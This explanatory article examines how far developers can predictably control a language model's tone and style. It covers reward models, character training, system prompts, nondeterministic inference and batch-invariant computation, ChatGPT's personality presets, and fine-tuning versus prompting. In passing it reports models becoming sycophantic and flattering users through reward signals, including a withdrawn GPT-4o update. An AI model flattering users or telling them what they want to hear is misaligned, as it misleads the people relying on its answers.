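# Can developers predictably control the tone and style of a language model?

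## What it means to control a model's tone

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further so that the text they add is a reply to the user. The tone and style of a reply are how it is written, as distinct from what it claims or does. They include whether the reply is warm or curt, formal or slangy, how long it is, whether it uses plain paragraphs or bullet points with emoji, and whether it keeps repeating the same pet phrase.

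Developers want a model to use the tone and style they choose. This matters because one default reaches many people. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its weekly users at over 800 million and doubted that any single personality could suit them all.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

Pre-training is the first stage, in which the model learns language. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, adjusting it to predict each next token a little better. The resulting "base model" can write in any of the styles in that text and uses whichever one the prompt suggests, so it has no consistent style of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continued the sentence "The president of the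 united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and then stopped.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example responses and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, this teaches the model to answer questions and often to repeat particular sequences of tokens, so stock phrases can enter the model's writing at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal example responses, some written by humans and some by existing models.

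In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt rather than being given an answer, and the developer's software scores them. An update then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the score applies to a whole response, this stage can reward qualities that no single word conveys, such as warmth.

Some of the scores come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from comparisons. A person (or, often now, another language model) looks at two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Training then fits a score r so that

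P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that A should win about 88% of the time. If the people comparing tend to pick the longer or friendlier response, r rises with length or friendliness, whether or not the developer wanted that. Lambert lists verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the familiar results. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point, which limits the damage.

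Developers usually combine several such reward signals. OpenAI checks, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and it says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Changing the weights can alter tone even if nobody mentions tone. Suppose, for example, that a plain response scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.6 for user approval, while a gushing one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, the plain response scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.74. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gushing one scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72.

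"Character training" is the part of this work that aims to give a model chosen traits and a chosen manner. It involves no special algorithm. Much of it is controlling the language in the training data, for instance by removing a stock opening such as "Certainly".

After training, the developer can still write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the system prompt for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which began, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." A system prompt doesn't change the trained model, so the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. Developers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can also adjust those directly. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect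 and effort, changes to activations next, and training highest. Prompting, in his words, "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

### Manner and content

To illustrate the difference between manner and content, Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply says the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm reply acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, but only the warm reply suggests picking the one or two points that the audience most needs to remember.

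In trained models too, a change in tone can change the content of an answer. Lambert prints the answers that six versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave when asked where to buy steroids. All six refuse, the unaltered model in five words. A version trained to be sarcastic mentions Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a poetic one describes rivers carving stone. A protective version offers information about legal alternatives, which the unaltered model does not.

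OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, separates tone and style from truthfulness and objectivity by what it should take to change them. All are defaults, but the context of a conversation can shift tone and style, while changing truthfulness or objectivity requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a case where the two meet, in which the model should be warm and polite but not tell white lies. Sycophancy is hard to classify because it can begin as a friendly tone and become a false assurance.

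Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager at OpenAI, said on the OpenAI Podcast that most users take "personality" to mean the whole product, including the font and the speed of the reply. She gave the example of a user who has been talking through a bad day and then mentions a cancer diagnosis. ChatGPT's automatic switcher passes the conversation to a model built for harder reasoning, which gives a clinical answer. ChatGPT suddenly seems cold to the user, although neither model's tone has changed.

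### Four senses of "predictable"

Suppose an insurer wants its claims chatbot to reliably write short, formal replies. "Reliably" could mean any of four things.

*Repeatability* means that the same input to the same model gives the same output. The insurer can check it by sending "Is my bicycle covered?" a hundred times and comparing the answers.

*Consistency* means that a model keeps the intended manner across different prompts and throughout a conversation, though its wording may vary freely.

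*Foreseeability* is a matter of what the developer knows in advance: how a change will alter the model's manner, before training or before release.

*Continuity* concerns versions. A new version has it if it keeps the manner of the old one, except where the developer intended a change.

A model can have one of these properties without another. The insurer's chatbot might repeat the bicycle answer word for word every time but turn chatty when a customer writes about a house fire, which makes it repeatable but inconsistent. Or it might phrase the bicycle answer differently each time, always in two formal sentences, and most customers wouldn't mind the variation. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on old letters from its legal department to make it more formal, the model might also start using "heretofore" in every other reply. The new style may be perfectly consistent even though nobody predicted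 it. And if the model's supplier later replaces it with one that is cheerful in every conversation, each version is consistent, but there is no continuity between them.

A developer may find it hard to keep a model's tone the same across training runs, even without changing anything on purpose. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports the view of an OpenAI developer who posts on X as "Roon". He holds that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on an unchanged dataset, because the process involves random elements. If he is right, a developer can't count on reproducing a model's tone by repeating its training, even if each finished model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Roon offered no measurements, so his remark doesn't show how large the shifts are. They would matter often, though, because a model can be retrained several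 times under one name. By May 2025, about a year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness, each with new training.

### Measuring manner

Testing control in any of these senses requires a way to measure tone and style, and four kinds of measure are common. The simplest is to count features such as words per reply, emoji, bullet points, or uses of a given word. Counts are exact but leave out context. When OpenAI looked for creature words that its models overused, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The second measure is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. For a 2025 study that Lambert describes in his lecture, he and three co-authors trained one to recognise from a response which persona a model had taken on. The third is human ratings, which include users' thumbs up or down, blind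 side-by-side comparisons, and what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it feels. People notice things that nobody thought to count, but they are slow, and a thumbs-up does not show whether the user liked the tone or the answer. The fourth is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares another model's responses and is fast enough for large samples. In the same 2025 study, the researchers told a model to embody one of two traits without naming its choice, had a judge decide which trait each of 25,000 responses expressed, and used the results to give each trait a rating like a chess player's. But the judge is also a trained model with its own biases, so its scores need checking against human ones.

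### The claim that control is improving

Since 2025, the laboratories have published several statements that together suggest they are learning to get a predictable tone and style from their models through better tuning and procedures, although they don't claim this outright in any of them.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it uses defaults "to make behavior predictable and controllable at scale", so that people can anticipate what a model will do without writing their own instructions each time. This is a statement of purpose, and "predictable" here mostly means consistent. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that implementing the Spec well "remains both an art and an active area of research".

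A month later, after tracing its models' odd overuse of goblin metaphors to a reward signal, OpenAI announced that the investigation had produced new tools to "audit model behavior and fix behavior problems at their root". Finding the cause of a habit after users have complained about it is useful and may well help the next version, but it falls short of knowing beforehand that the habit will appear.

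OpenAI made the procedural promises in May 2025, just after it withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The company said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also wrote "We can't predict every issue", and gave changes in tone or style as an example of the subtle problems that real-world use helps it spot.

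*Persona vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, deals directly with whether developers can predict changes in a model's personality. Anthropic admitted there that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science", and presented a way to estimate from the training data, before any training, how a model's personality will change. The method did well in experiments on two small open models. These concentrated on evil, sycophancy and making up facts, which are only partly matters of tone, with some attention to politeness and humour. Anthropic claimed "some handle" on the problem, but the trade publication VentureBeat went further, writing of developers designing models with "a more stable and predictable personality".

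The people who do the work at OpenAI sounded more cautious. Christina Kim, a research lead on post-training (the stages after pre-training), said on the OpenAI Podcast that shaping a personality is "very much like art". She described many subtle tweaks to the rewards and a constant risk of losing something users value, such as warmth. The guests assumed that every new model will have its own quirks, and they wanted users to be able to switch a quirk off. Romaniuk pointed out that this limits how hard a developer can train against one, because a model trained never to use em dashes would fail a user who asks for them.

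Lambert, who has helped to build several open models including Tülu 3, is more doubtful. In *Character training*, an early 2025 essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that models can capture many behaviours but that "getting them to reliably behave how we want is the hardest part". The current text of his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the sentence and adds that the difficulty lies "in a long tail of niche situations". This narrows the complaint to consistency in unusual cases, which is compatible with real progress on ordinary ones. His view of the state of knowledge has changed less. The essay described character training as "effectively non-existent on the web", and his course note still calls it "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026".

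Laboratories may know a good deal about controlling tone that they have not published, so the thin public literature does not show that they lack control. Lambert guesses that a leading laboratory has ten or more internal evaluations for every public one. But the lack of publication is weak evidence that they have control, too. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o a noticeably chirpier manner in February 2025 and documented almost none of the change, Interconnects listed three possible explanations: OpenAI was moving too fast to write it up, did not want competitors to copy the character, or could not measure the difference as a set of specific traits.

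## Getting identical output from identical input

Chatbots usually don't give the same output every time they receive the same input, though a computer running the same program on the same data ought to. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest is a side effect of how servers share work among users, and it persists after a developer turns the randomness off.

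### Sampling and temperature

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the developer may be able to set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

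Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens to greet a customer: "Hello" with a score of 2, "Hi" with 1 and "Hey" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles every score, and the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At temperature 2, they are closer together, at about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is known as greedy sampling.

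Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model's most probable style more frequent, but doesn't change which style that is. An insurer that wants "Hello" would benefit from lowering it here. If the model had given "Hey" the highest score, the same change would have made the chatbot more casual.

A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The French technology site Clubic illustrates it with a sentence about where a cat is sleeping. "Sofa" has a probability of 40 per cent, "rug" 30 and "bed" 20, and thousands of other tokens share the last 10. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three and rescales them to about 44, 33 and 22 per cent.

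The "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same series of draws. In principle, then, a developer can get the same reply every time either by setting the temperature to 0 or by leaving it alone and fixing the seed. The German consultancy trendig tried both on a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, for a 2026 article, trendig's *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to make a language model repeat itself"). The prompt asked for three reasons why an unreliable software test might pass on a second attempt, in one sentence each. The author sent it 100 times under each of six settings and counted the distinct replies:

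| Seed | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 100 |
| The same for every call | 30 | 26 |
| Different for every call | 27 | 100 |

At temperature 1, fixing the seed cut the number of distinct replies from 100 to 26, but it should have cut it to one. At temperature 0 the seed made no real difference, as expected, since nothing is drawn at random. Ignoring punctuation, capitals and spacing changed none of the counts, so the distinct replies all differed in wording. The author concluded that the variation probably arises before the draw, in the model's scores. Neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to 0 made the replies identical, though the test covered only one prompt and one small model, so the counts may not apply to others.

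### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

The fullest public explanation of why identical input can produce different output is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It starts with rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in "floating-point" form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Horace He added four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals for a sum that should be 0.

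A model's scores come from long sums, whose last digits depend on the order of addition. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most models, do thousands of calculations at once, and some GPU programs add the results in whichever order the calculations finish, so the total can vary from run to run. The programs that compute a model's next token normally don't do this, although it is often given as the reason the order changes between runs. When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit each time.

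Other users' requests change the order of the additions. A server processes many people's requests together, in a batch, to make full use of its GPUs, and the GPU software chooses the fastest way to divide up each sum for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request is alone, two processors can share its sum, computing (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each processor computes whole sums from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results are equal in exact arithmetic, but their last digits may differ because of rounding.

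The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which users cannot see or control. The server would give the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but to any one user the replies appear to vary at random. Servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

Most of these differences are too small to affect the reply. A difference changes it only when the scores of the top two tokens are so close that a different last digit reverses their order. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after it can differ too.

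In his main experiment, He gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That split accounts for only two groups, so the other variants must have come from near-ties later in the replies.

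Microsoft researchers found a similar pattern across many prompts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then again on a server handling several at once. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, most stopped matching almost immediately. This may overstate how different the replies were. If the researchers compared tokens position by position, one extra word would misalign everything after it, even if the rest of the reply said the same thing.

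None of these experiments measured tone. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are equally formal, and all 80 accounts of Feynman may well have had the same encyclopaedic tone. An insurer could accept that kind of variation. But a near-tie can also occur at a word that sets the tone of what follows, such as the greeting, and for these prompts the model's tone could change with the load on the server. The risk is probably greater in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, reports that small rounding differences early in the reasoning can change the steps that follow and affect whether the answer is right. It also identifies the number and type of GPUs and the batch size as causes of variation.

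### Batch-invariant computation

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. He calls this "batch-invariant" computation. Only three operations in a typical model involve sums whose order can change: a normalisation step that rescales the model's internal numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, He's team divided the work the same way for all batch sizes. This ran about 20 per cent slower than the standard GPU library.

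Attention took more care, because a server may process a long text all at once or in several parts. To keep the GPU busy, the software usually divides the text into as many pieces as it needs at that moment. With four processors, for example, it divides 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, and the boundaries move whenever the number of pieces changes. He's team instead fixed the size of a piece. If the size is 256, the same text always divides into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

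With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. This is good evidence that batch size had caused the variation, at least on that server. The changes also slowed generation. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention step.

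Later measurements of the cost vary widely with the model, the hardware and the workload:

- SGLang is an open-source program for running models on a developer's own servers. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the group behind it put the average slowdown at about 34 per cent for its two faster versions. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs and the deterministic mode only ever gave one.
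- Gond and colleagues looked at what happens when one user in a batch needs determinism. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required identical output, SGLang had to run the whole batch in the slower way, and the total fell to about 415.
- Zhao and colleagues timed one step of text generation for a batch of 32 requests. It took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant computation.

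Both of these 2026 papers propose a faster method. Gond and colleagues let the server write at full speed and then check the output. The server recomputes a few dozen tokens at a time under fixed conditions, releases those that match and rewrites the reply from the first that doesn't. Over half of the requests needed no rewriting, and the check slows only requests that require determinism. Zhao and colleagues noticed that GPU programs mostly give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. They process each prompt on its own, then add dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model is writing. This brought the step down to 32.6 milliseconds, and their server handled between 15 and 324 per cent more work than one using batch-invariant computation. Those are the inventors' own figures, from their own test workloads. The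 guarantee lapses if the operator changes the type of GPU, the software version, the number format or the way in which several GPUs divide the model.

The same techniques can make training repeatable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's responses and another usually computes the updates, and the two round differently. LMSYS combined SGLang's deterministic mode with a training program called slime, controlled several other sources of variation, and trained Qwen3-8B twice with identical results at every step it plotted. This qualifies Roon's remark that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data. On a small model, at least, a team willing to accept slower training can remove the variation between runs on the same data. It would still have to test the effects of changing the data, which is normally the reason for training again.

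### What developers can use in 2026

A developer who runs an open model can turn on determinism with a single setting. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, this is the batch-invariant mode, which is still in beta according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Earlier vLLM documentation restricted the mode to NVIDIA's H and B series of GPUs, but it now also supports some older NVIDIA chips, as well as AMD and Intel ones. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists that program's deterministic mode as off by default. In 2025, LMSYS recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it slows inference.

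Both programs also accept a seed for each request. SGLang uses the seed to compute a small random-looking adjustment to each token's score, then picks the token with the highest result. Since the scores no longer depend on the batch, the same prompt and seed give the same reply even at a temperature above 0. A developer can therefore vary replies by changing the seed and still reproduce any one of them exactly, for example to investigate a complaint about its tone.

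These modes are more reliable on some models than on others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) required the same prompt and the same starting point for the random draws to produce scores identical to the last bit, as long as the model and the server's configuration stayed the same. They then varied the batch size, how the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused stored work from earlier requests, among other things. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four production setups passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. In one setup, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batch sizes, against 70 for its normal mode. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so this result doesn't contradict anything vLLM's developers claim. A mismatch in the last bit also rarely changes a word. But a developer who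 needs identical text should test the exact model and setup rather than rely on the setting alone.

Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, and proved mathematically that its design meets their standard, given some assumptions about the underlying software. The server passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's.

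Customers of the large commercial laboratories have less control, and they have lost some of it on the newest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, can't run without reasoning, so its users can't set a temperature. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 on a small GPT-5 model got an error because only the default of 1 was available.

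Anthropic has done much the same. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or the related top-k setting, and that these settings will be ignored. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* announces the same change for that model. Anthropic's *Release notes* suggest that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. A developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), warns that a request sent directly to Anthropic with a non-default value now fails with an error. It recommends guiding style through the prompt instead. According to the post, Anthropic also states that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical output. If so, developers have lost less control than it might seem.

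Without these controls, most people building on the strongest commercial models cannot make them repeat output exactly. The models' style may still vary little, because a model can word every reply differently and yet overuse the same few expressions. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 guide, for example, that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions".

### The limits of repeatability

Repeatability helps developers improve a model's tone. If a developer edits one line of a system prompt and the reply changes, they can be certain that the edit caused the change if the server is deterministic. On an ordinary server, the reply might have changed anyway. But a single repeatable reply is a poor sample of how a model behaves. In the example of the three greetings, a test at temperature 0 would show "Hello" every time, but a chatbot released at temperature 1 would say "Hey" to one customer in eleven.

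A deterministic mode does not make the tone consistent across different prompts, even those that differ only in wording, such as "Is my bicycle covered?" and "Does my policy cover my bike?" The same prompt also stops producing identical output when the supplier replaces the model, unless the developer has requested a fixed snapshot.

Even for a single prompt, the repeated reply may be a bad one. Qin and colleagues point out that a server can meet their definition while producing output that differs from what the model should have produced, because the definition only compares one run with another. A reply can also have the wrong tone every time. If a customer writes that her house has burned down and the model's most likely reply opens with "Great question!", a deterministic server at temperature 0 will send that opening to everyone who writes the same message.

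## Setting tone by instruction

If an insurer's chatbot opens with "Great question!" when a customer reports a house fire, the developer's quickest fix is to forbid the phrase in the system prompt. How well this works depends on the model and the rest of its input.

### How an instruction reaches the model

A language model works from a single sequence of tokens, so the chatbot's software must put every instruction in that sequence before the model starts writing. For the insurer, the sequence might begin with the model supplier's rules, continue with the insurer's system prompt and end with the conversation so far. Marker tokens show where each part starts and whether it comes from the supplier, the developer or the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* recommends defining personality in the developer's part, where it can govern length, structure and tone in every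 conversation.

Several layers can shape ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI supplies a default personality, which users can replace with a preset. Users can also write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) describes as standing preferences about tone, level of detail and areas of focus. ChatGPT may also add saved memories from earlier chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that a "Personality System Prompt Update" made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational that January, so at least some of the personality is ordinary text.

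An instruction changes the probability of each token. Suppose the developer in the earlier example of three greetings adds "Be casual", which raises the score of "Hey" from 0 to 3. The probability of "Hey" rises from 9 to 67 per cent, but "Hello" still has a 24 per cent chance, so about one customer in four gets the more formal greeting. The rest of the input, such as an angry message from the customer, also affects the scores.

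When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec gives priority to the company's own rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last to defaults such as ordinary tone. The model learns this ranking by training on conversations that contain conflicts, where it is rewarded for following the instruction with more authority. If an insurer requires formal English and a customer asks for pirate slang, the model should stay formal. But the ranking is learned like the model's other behaviour, and no separate program enforces it, so the model can still get a conflict wrong.

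OpenAI warns that instructions during a chat can override a ChatGPT preset, and that a saved memory that the user wants serious, professional responses may do the same. A preset also doesn't apply to everything ChatGPT writes. For example, a user who has chosen the Friendly style and asks for a cover letter should get a letter that suits the employer.

### ChatGPT's presets and controls

OpenAI expanded these settings partly because users missed an older model. It withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, then restored GPT-4o after some subscribers said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their extra options for customisation.

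By late 2026 there were six presets besides the default. OpenAI illustrates them with sample answers to the same questions. These are the openings for "How does photosynthesis work?":

| Style | Opening of the sample answer |
|---|---|
| Default | "Photosynthesis is essentially how plants, algae, and some bacteria turn light into food" |
| Friendly | "Plants pull off a neat trick: they turn light into food" |
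| Candid | "Photosynthesis is how plants turn sunlight into usable energy" |
| Professional | "At a high level, photosynthesis is how plants use light energy" |
| Quirky | "Photosynthesis is the quiet alchemy plants perform while pretending to be ordinary greenery" |
| Efficient | "Light energy converts carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen" |
| Cynical | "Plants have figured out how to eat sunlight, which is frankly showing off" |

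On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added four finer controls to ChatGPT, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each one to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that the controls probably work as an extension of custom instructions.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes what each setting should do. Less warmth should make the tone more emotionally neutral without changing the length or completeness of replies. Fewer emoji should mean using them sparingly in chatty replies and not at all in informational ones, while the opposite setting should add only slightly more. The headers control should shift the balance between paragraphs and formatting such as lists and tables.

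The controls were still there in October 2026, when the consumer-technology writer Kim Komando remarked in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026) that most people had never opened them. But OpenAI had withdrawn a seventh preset, Nerdy, in March 2026 and moved its users to the default. In October it introduced GPT-6 to ordinary chats. The model is trained to choose the layout of each answer, including charts and buttons. Users can switch off a setting called "Layout and visuals", but Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* notes that some visual elements may still appear.

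ChatGPT Work, a separate mode for longer tasks, can also learn a style from examples. A September 2026 article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, "ChatGPT will now write like its user and read e-mails and messages too" (title translated from Bengali), reports that ChatGPT, with permission, analyses a user's e-mails, messages and files and copies the user's favourite phrases, sign-offs and capitalisation habits. Users therefore don't have to describe their own style in words, which is hard to do.

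OpenAI planned to merge the Chat and Work modes in December 2026, and some early testers thought the merger undid their settings. One complained on Reddit that the personality they had built up was gone, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. The site's editor asked both existing modes "How are you?" Chat replied with a smiley, a joke about Mondays and a question in return, while Work gave two polite sentences. One exchange in each mode isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from a different model, different instructions from OpenAI, or chance. But the complaints suggest that users' settings control only part of the tone they get.

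### Whether the settings change only manner

OpenAI says that a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, and that the four controls don't change its capabilities either. Neither help page gives test results to support these claims.

The sample answers on those pages sometimes differ in substance. When a user asks whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Efficient answer is that it's possible but limited, while the Candid answer is "not really". Another user asks, "Am I overthinking this?" because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Friendly, Professional and Candid answers are that the user probably is, while the Efficient answer is that nothing can be concluded without more data. In the examples for the warmth control, only the less warm answer includes advice to research the company before a job interview.

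This is weak evidence against OpenAI's claim. The company printed the examples to illustrate style, and a model that picks tokens at random may give different verdicts even under a single preset. A fair test would send the same questions many times under every preset, grade the answers for accuracy and completeness, and check whether the grades vary more between presets than between repeated runs of one preset.

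The claim is more plausible for capability than for content. Telling a model to be sarcastic probably doesn't stop it from solving an equation. But Efficient is meant to produce shorter answers, and a shorter answer usually leaves something out. OpenAI's definition of "less warm" includes a request to keep the reply equally long and complete, perhaps because colder replies otherwise tended to be shorter.

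### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

When an instruction doesn't produce the intended tone, a developer can train the model on examples instead. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) compared the two methods on three small models. The goal was answers that would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud.

Their measure was the Flesch reading-ease score, a formula that gives higher values to easier text:

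score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

Short words and short sentences raise it. Marquardt and Brule counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the training data by writing questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rewriting each answer in a conversational tone. Only answers that scored 75 or more were kept. This left 10,000 pairs, including 1,000 set aside for testing. The system prompt for the models without fine-tuning specified a natural, conversational tone, one to four sentences, and a Flesch score above 60. The fine-tuned models received a shorter prompt that specified only the tone.

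| Model | Instruction only | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | Fine-tuned on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 23–95% | 46–98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46% | 90% | 98% |

The percentages are the share of test replies that counted as conversational. Llama's result is a range because the researchers trained it under 18 combinations of settings, such as the size of each update. With 100 examples, only three of the 18 passed 90 per cent, although the paper says most did. Even with 9,000 examples, the most cautious settings left Llama at about 50 per cent. A developer who fine-tunes for tone therefore can't assume a given number of examples will be enough.

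The results also depended on how precisely the computer stored the model's numbers. Before any training, about 33 per cent of Llama's replies passed with the numbers stored in 16 bits, and about 22 per cent with most of them stored in 8 bits to save memory. So an instruction tested on one version of an open model may work less well on a compressed copy.

Fine-tuning had a large advantage in this experiment, but several design choices favoured it. The researchers selected the training answers with the same formula they used for the test. They tried one long system prompt without sample answers, although their own introduction describes sample answers as a popular way to clarify an instruction. All three models were small, and none is recent as of 2026. GPT-4.1 mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, followed the same prompt noticeably better than GPT-4o mini, so the gap may well be narrower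 on current models. Restack, the company behind the study, sells software for deploying custom models.

The formula is also a poor measure of tone. If an insurer replied "We won't pay. Go away.", the message would score 103, which would count as excellent for conversation even though the reply is rude. The study is better evidence that fine-tuning makes a model use short words and sentences than that it makes a model pleasant to talk to.

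Marquardt and Brule checked whether the replies had kept their content by using another model to turn each reply and its expected answer into lists of numbers, then measuring how similar the lists were. Fine-tuning raised the similarity, from 0.79 to about 0.85 for Llama under most settings, which makes a serious loss of content unlikely. But the expected answers were in the conversational style, so part of the gain may come from matching style. A reply with one wrong date could also still score well.

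Their overall conclusion agrees with that of a broader review of the research, *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), which found that fine-tuning gives more consistent results than prompting but requires more computing and data. An insurer could reasonably begin with instructions and fine-tune a model only if the instructions fail on real questions.

### Several instructions at once

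Marquardt and Brule's system prompt set several requirements, and in their sample replies the models met some but not others. Asked about the advantage of a tool that automates software releases, GPT-4o mini stayed within the four-sentence limit by writing three, but its reply scored only 34 for reading ease. Llama began conversationally, with "So", but exceeded the limit and added a numbered list. After fine-tuning, both models gave short answers that scored at least 75 for reading ease.

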